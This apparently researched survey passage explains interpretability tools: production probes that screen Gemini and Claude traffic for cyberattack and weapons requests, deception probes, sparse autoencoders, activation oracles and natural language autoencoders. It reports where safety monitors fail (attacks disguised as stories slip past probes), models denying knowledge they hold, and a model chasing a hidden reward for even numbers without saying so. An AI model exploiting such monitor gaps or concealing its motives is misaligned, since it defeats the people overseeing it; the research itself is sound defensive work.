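AI companies already use probes to detect dangerous requests, which does not require knowing what the model believes. Probes appeal mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team started with a linear probe that averages its score over every token. It missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, some about a million tokens long. A hundred-token request is a ten-thousandth of a million-token prompt, so its score barely changes the average. The team prefers to replace this probe with a small nonlinear one that scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

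| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The preferred probe's error is close to the language-model judge's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the judge only the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Disguised attacks, which another model had rewritten as stories, remain a serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

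Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language-model classifier. The final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness.

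For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In both systems, a second model checks the doubtful cases, so the probe can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a detector working alone. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a different deployment at the Japanese technology company Rakuten, where probes built on sparse autoencoder features detect personal data at a tenth to a five-hundredth of the cost of typical language-model judges.

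### Which concept did the probe find?

Using a probe to make claims about a model's state requires knowing exactly what it detects, though a probe can be a useful filter without that knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that separating two correlated concepts takes a lot of work. The paper studies a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they know them. On Llama 3.3 70B, an existing deception probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing.

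Al Zami and colleagues instead tried difference-of-means directions, built from the model's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. Adding characters who feign ignorance improved the ranking. However, a direction built from the new characters alone flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether true or false. Most of the lies in the dataset are such denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. When the researchers kept only replies with identical wording, the role-play directions did no better on Llama than random directions could.

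They then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer, by inserting the same denial after 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details of real places. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But a classifier given only the questions could still tell the two sets apart 95% of the time, so the direction might partly reflect the questions' topic or form.

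A probe's score doesn't show whether the probe detects the intended concept or something correlated with it. To rule out an alternative, researchers have to think of it and collect examples where only one of the two is present. Even then, they won't know whether the model uses the concept. Probes can also miss a concept that is present in every activation if nobody has thought to label examples of it for training.

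## What do sparse autoencoders add, and where do they fall short?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labels or a chosen concept. If the model stores its concepts as directions and uses few of them at once, the directions that best rebuild its activations may be those concepts, including some that no researcher would have thought to look for.

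### How it takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths, f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers call these learned directions features, although they may not match the concepts the model uses. The dictionary of features is much larger than the activation. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

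Training adjusts both halves to minimize, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a charge of λ for each feature with a strength above zero.

Suppose an activation from a question about baseball has three numbers, h = (1.9, 3.2, 0.7). The encoder gives a strength of 3 to a "baseball" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a strength of 1 to a "question" feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

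h = 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.2, −0.1)

The last vector is the error, the part that the two features leave out. Its squared length is 0.06, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26. Without the "question" feature, the squared error would be 1.14 and the loss 1.24, so including the feature lowers the loss. With λ = 2, the loss would be 4.06 with the feature and 3.14 without it, so training would favour dropping it.

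SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the list sparse. The first ones used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and penalized the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features. This penalty also weakens features that should be active. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets scores below it to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. If the encoder in the example had also given "cooking" a score of 0.2, a TopK SAE with K = 2 or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would set that score to zero and leave "baseball" at 3.

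The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect.

### How features get their names

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no description. To describe a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a language model what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 passages per feature. They then gave the description to a second copy of the language model that wrote it, asked that copy to distinguish 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 that don't, and used its accuracy as the feature's interpretability score.

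The automatic label for a sparse autoencoder feature can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Another feature from the same model has a label that seems right, "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It seems to represent an English phrase more than the idea of a living room, which English examples alone could not have shown.

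Training SAEs for a whole family of models takes more compute than most research groups have, so many rely on public releases. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million, with typically 10 to 150 active at once. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. One feature responds to online scams and fraudulent emails, including the words "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding". The release also includes transcoders, related tools that imitate an MLP's computation and help researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

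### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and that choice affects what the features mean. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A small dictionary might have one feature for baseball, while a larger one has separate features for baseball rules and baseball players. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because one "baseball rules" feature can replace a "baseball" feature and a "rules" feature that would otherwise both be active. A researcher studying how the model represents baseball will get a different answer from each dictionary, and there may be no correct size.

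Feature absorption causes a feature that otherwise looks reliable to stay off for some inputs it should respond to. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the S feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active feature. But the S feature now responds to "snake" and "sample" and not to "short". Its label is based on the texts where it responds most strongly, so the label doesn't show this exception.

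Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with Matryoshka training, which seems to reduce absorption. The first features in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest, so a general feature is less likely to stay inactive when a specialized one is active. McDougall and colleagues list the effect of Matryoshka training on splitting as an open question.

### What the dictionary leaves out

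An SAE can also miss concepts altogether. How often this happens is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations, building each from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common directions appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each 3,200 features with about 20 active at once to match the data.

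All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A rare direction adds little to the average error, so giving it a feature barely improves the training objective.

The test may be harder than the real task, since Garg and colleagues estimate that a linear readout needs far more than 100 dimensions to separate 20 active features cleanly. But when every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them in the same crowded space, so crowding alone can't explain what it missed in the original test. The other three recovered almost none there, despite an FVE of about 0.67, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

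How rare a concept is depends on the SAE's training text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAE features to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their original SAEs had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, with no real replies from the model. Further training on actual chats improved the best single feature considerably, but closed only about half of its performance gap with a linear probe.

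Some of the missing information ends up in the reconstruction error, which is easy to mistake for noise. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe to detect harmful intent from the original activations and another to detect it from the SAE's reconstructions. On new prompts of a familiar kind, the AUROC was 0.002 lower with the reconstructions. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the SAE's extra training on chats. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent, and losing it lowered the probe's performance most on the unfamiliar prompts.

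### Good scores from random networks

Interpretable features are not enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned, because SAEs trained on models with random weights can produce them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels. Labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially among the larger models. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

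A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for individual words, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The standard interpretability score doesn't measure this difference.

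Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, with a trained model and a partly random SAE. They started each feature in a random direction and kept its cosine similarity with that direction at 0.8 or more throughout training (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The restricted SAEs also did about as well as fully trained ones at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others. For another SAE design, the restriction lowered FVE only from 0.85 to 0.79.

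This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of each direction's squared length free to change, which is a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions, FVE dropped to 0.58, and scores on the fact-editing test fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Single features with frozen directions were still as good as trained ones at identifying simple concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any common concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a final judgment on SAEs.

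### Comparisons with simpler methods

For a more practical test, Kantamneni and colleagues examined whether SAEs help with probing, using 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects from grammar to the sport an athlete plays. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They expected this to help most when data was poor, because a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less able to learn noise.

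One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a researcher's existing tools improves results. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two picks on new test data. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the options led them to pick one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with few training examples or unbalanced classes either. They did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

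Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes read only the last token. When they added a non-SAE probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. Across eight newer SAE designs, performance rose slightly with release date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

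Smith and colleagues found a similar result on harmful requests. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the reverse. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, only many smaller ones that a probe can combine, or it may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

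*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma 2's SAE features, and a language model wrote passages with and without each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, while the SAE method used the feature with the matching label. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is an average that drops sharply if any one grade is low.

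| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

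Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, its AUROC rose to 0.917. That is still only about as good as counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offered a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active in others, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these features, results for several sites came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but were still below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the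 grade for including the concept.

These results support the view that bad labels made SAEs look worse at steering than they are. The LoRA score is only loosely comparable, because it comes from the original 500 concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method also depends on labelled posts, which gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

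### Looking for unknown concepts

In all these comparisons, the researcher already knew which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong test. They accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but think they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. For instance, an auditor might use them to discover what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might use them to find unexpected predictors of disease.

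SAEs also exposed dataset flaws in the studies that reported negative results. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison, so the SAEs had helped improve the data for the linear probe that outperformed them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A punctuation feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

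Even here, a simpler method could have worked. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE does have the advantage of separating several cues that a probe merges into one direction, and public dictionaries are already labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of which were mislabelled according to a panel of three language models. They trained classifiers on the faulty labels and tested them on the mislabelled sentences. A classifier built on a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the panel considerably more often than a logistic regression probe did.

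Smith and colleagues remain interested in SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour and see some promise in audits, where teams have used them to search for a model's hidden objective. They no longer expect SAEs to transform interpretability, and they suspect the field has invested too much in them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team released the new dictionaries even though it had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

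Discovering a concept also depends on its being in the SAE's dictionary. The experiment with artificial activations suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and the behaviour an auditor worries about most may seldom occur in the SAE's training text. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can steer the model with it to check what it does, but the model may still have the concept even if no such feature turns up.

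## How is a language model trained to describe activations in sentences?

Vocabulary lenses and sparse autoencoders describe an activation with items from a fixed list of tokens or learned features. A verbalizer is a language model that describes activations in sentences, so in principle it could describe a concept that has no single-token name and no learned feature. Training one is hard because nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions.

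### Untrained readers

The first verbalizers needed no training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) relies on a language model's existing ability to summarize a passage, but puts an activation where the passage would be. The prompt has a few placeholder tokens followed by a request to summarize the message. While the model processes this prompt, *SelfIE* overwrites the placeholders' vectors at an early layer with an activation recorded on another prompt. The model then writes its summary as usual.

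A summary made like this can run on past anything in the activation. Given an activation for Mount Everest, the model might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the name came from the activation. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the summary:

relevance = p(word | earlier words, activation) − p(word | earlier words)

A score near zero means the word would have been about as likely without the activation. In this example, "Everest" should score high and "attraction" low.

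*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general framework. The researcher chooses a model to read the activation, a prompt for that model, the position and layer at which to insert the activation, and a transformation to apply to it first. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer unchanged. Different prompts can extract different information. For example, inserting a country's activation in place of X in "The capital of X is" tests whether the reading model can name the capital from that activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a prompt that asks for a description to read the activation of the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great, so the model seems to identify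 the person over several layers.

Moving an activation to a new prompt prevents the reading model from using anything else in the original text, but the model can still add its own knowledge. If it writes "Paris" after reading an activation for France, the capital may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation.

Untrained readers are also unreliable because a model processing ordinary text never receives a middle-layer activation in an early layer. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in December 2024, deals with this by training the reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes each training example as a set of activations, a question about them and the right answer. The researchers know the answer because they planted the information. They might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, let it hold a conversation, and record its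 activations. The reader then gets those activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples, the reader gets activations from the conversation but not from the instruction, so it has to infer the instruction from its effects.

### Activation oracles

LatentQA and its first successors trained readers for narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a model's instructions or its beliefs about the user. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried to train a reader that could answer any question. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then a question in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

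Early in the oracle's own stack of layers, the researchers add each recorded activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). Making v ten times longer would not change the result. This lets one oracle read activations from different layers, and even differences between activations, without separate tuning. The team first tried replacing h with the activation, as LatentQA does, but at this layer the vectors grew about 100,000-fold during training.

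The training mix has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A short answer, such as "Formal and professional" |
| Classification, from seven existing datasets | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The text just before or just after the activations |

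Context prediction needs no labels because the original text supplies the answer, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then tested it on fine-tuned versions. In one test, the fine-tuned model plays Taboo, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle reads activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word and answers the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It sometimes gets the word right, even though its training included no secret words.

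More varied training helped in most cases. The researchers added the three kinds of data one at a time. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mix was best in ten and within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Each addition also made the dataset larger, so they separately compared mixes of the same size, 400,000 examples, on Qwen3-8B. A mix with 60% context prediction beat a mix of only questions and classification on most measures, although it contained far fewer direct questions. Training on the full million examples worked better still.

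The size of the benefit depends on the model and the task. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On open models, accuracy on questions about the person rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for one trained on the full mix. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no measurable difference there.

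Half a year later, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argued in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions require details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them may reward guessing. In the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Making only this change raised the chance-adjusted score on the researchers' own tests from 0.244 to 0.310.

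Bauer and colleagues also fed in activations from five neighbouring layers at once, used the model's own text for context prediction, and doubled the strength of the inserted activation. Together, the changes raised the score to 0.435. They call the gains in capability marginal and consider the more specific answers and fewer false claims a bigger improvement for users. They also tried training on narrow tasks, but this never consistently beat simple linear probes.

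The reader can be a different model from the one it reads. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) places an adapter, a small trainable module, between the two models so that one reader can read several models. In the first stage of training, the reader stays fixed while the adapter learns to convert activations into a form from which the reader can reproduce the original text. The adapter and reader then both train on question-answer pairs. Here too, larger and more varied sets of questions improved the answers.

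### Predictive concept decoders

An activation oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper from the research group Transluce, make the answer easier to trace by restricting what the reader receives. An encoder first reduces the activation a to a few active concepts:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

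W_enc scores the activation against 32,768 concept directions, b is a constant vector, and TopK keeps only the 16 highest scores. W_emb turns these back into a vector, a′, which goes to the decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model.

The encoder has the same form as a TopK sparse autoencoder's, but it learns to help a decoder predict text rather than to rebuild the activation. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The model reads the first two pieces, and the encoder compresses the model's activations from the second. The decoder gets only these compressed activations and predicts the third piece token by token. The encoder and decoder learn together, so the encoder keeps concepts that help with this prediction.

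The team then freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as the user's occupation. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't tailor its list of concepts to a particular answer. On questions about age and gender, which weren't in this training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the whole activation. It did poorly when the team replaced the encoder with one from an ordinary SAE.

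An auditor can check the decoder's answer against the list of concepts. When a model refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. Concepts with labels about liability were active. But these labels come from the same kind of automatic process as SAE labels, and they can be hard to connect to the answer. In one example, the decoder had to recognize that the model assumed its user was a man, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

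The bottleneck also has drawbacks. Without a correction during training, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active. The concepts stopped becoming more interpretable after about 100 million tokens of training, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. The bottleneck also made the decoder's answers worse on some harder tasks.

### Natural language autoencoders

All these methods rely on questions whose answers someone knows, or on predicting text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented a way to train a verbalizer without either. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the text must have carried much of its information. Training can therefore reward good descriptions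 without anyone knowing what a good description would be.

Given an activation, an NLA works as follows:

1. The researchers rescale the activation h to a fixed length and insert it into a prompt that asks for a description. It replaces the embedding of a special token, which is the vector the model would normally look up for that token.
2. The verbalizer, a fine-tuned copy of the model, writes a description z, usually four or five short paragraphs.
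3. The reconstructor reads z. It is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that h came from.
4. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns the reconstructor's activation at its last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

The last step is necessary because the reconstructor has read a description, not the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation at that point is the state of a model that has just read a prompt containing a description, so it needs converting.

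Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the inserted activation much longer than a normal token embedding. They suspect that this helps it pass through the early layers mostly unchanged and reach layers that can interpret it. Bauer and colleagues found that inserting activations this way worked significantly worse for their oracles than adding them a little later in the model, though they didn't run a formal comparison.

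The loss is the average squared error over many activations and the descriptions sampled for them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

As with sparse autoencoders, the usual measure of success is the FVE. Here it equals 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. In the NLA every activation has length 1, so V equals 1 minus the squared length of the mean. If the squared length of the mean is 0.2, V is 0.8. An NLA with an average error L of 0.24 then has an FVE of 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

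### Training the two halves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the two copies of the model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, a warm start before the main training, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token embedding and at first writes nonsense. They cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

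For this step, Claude is instructed to say what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in order to predict the next words. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's analysis mentions the style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The NLA therefore starts from one model's guesses about the internal processing of another, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases. The style of these analyses, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists to the end of training.

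After the warm start, the verbalizer improves by reinforcement learning. The reconstruction error can't directly show how to adjust the verbalizer's weights, because the description between them is a series of separate word choices. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.32. The average is 0.25, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first two and less likely to write ones like the last two. This method of comparing samples within a group is called GRPO, and the team used it for the NLAs it released for open models.

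The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the new descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer and reconstructor get separate updates in the same training step, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scoring function.

The reward doesn't require readable text, so the two halves could learn a code that people can't read. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Besides the warm start, the researchers use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. A description that reconstructs the activation slightly better can therefore earn a lower reward overall if the reference model would be very unlikely to write it.

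Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The paper's NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so their reconstructions miss 20 to 40% of the variance.

To check for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the wording of descriptions while keeping their meaning. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a code. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, and the descriptions contained a substantial rate of false claims throughout.

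*Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes almost the same method, which Chalnev developed independently. This version, for Qwen3-8B, starts from an activation oracle and uses questions and token prediction for the warm start instead of summaries. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which reached about 0.8. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an error of 0.4. With the variance of 0.8 from the example above, the FVE would be 0.5.

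Chalnev is more doubtful about the results. The training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and the easiest way to do that may be to guess the original passage. In a test of 1,000 activations, Chalnev found that 95.7% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original activation than to any other, but notes that this mostly confirms that the round trip works and is little evidence of whether the descriptions are good.

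### Adding and subtracting activations

An NLA trains on single activations from one model, but auditors often want to read something else, such as the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. They started with word analogies. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and had the verbalizer describe the result.

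When the activations came from the words themselves, 80–87% of descriptions named the target word, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted one. An added word might have suggested the target by itself, so the researchers also looked only at analogies where the third word's activation never led to a description naming the target. The descriptions still named it 77–82% of the time. The results were weaker when the activations came from the tokens after the word, and at one of those tokens the descriptions named none of the words.

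The same NLAs also reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned versions of their models with little loss, except on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where quality dropped noticeably. An auditor may therefore not need a new NLA for every fine-tuned version. For most of the Taboo models, a description of the difference from the original model revealed the secret word. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved results on Taboo models left out of this training.

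### Steering with an edited description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can also use an NLA to change what a model does. The first step is to edit the description by hand. The reconstructor then converts both versions, and the difference between the results gives a direction for the edit:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Adding the difference Δ to h, rather than replacing h with the edited reconstruction, keeps the part of the original activation that each reconstruction leaves out.

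Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit several times. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered at that one token with the difference between the two reconstructions. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had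 located the planning.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions at the end of the formula, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector.

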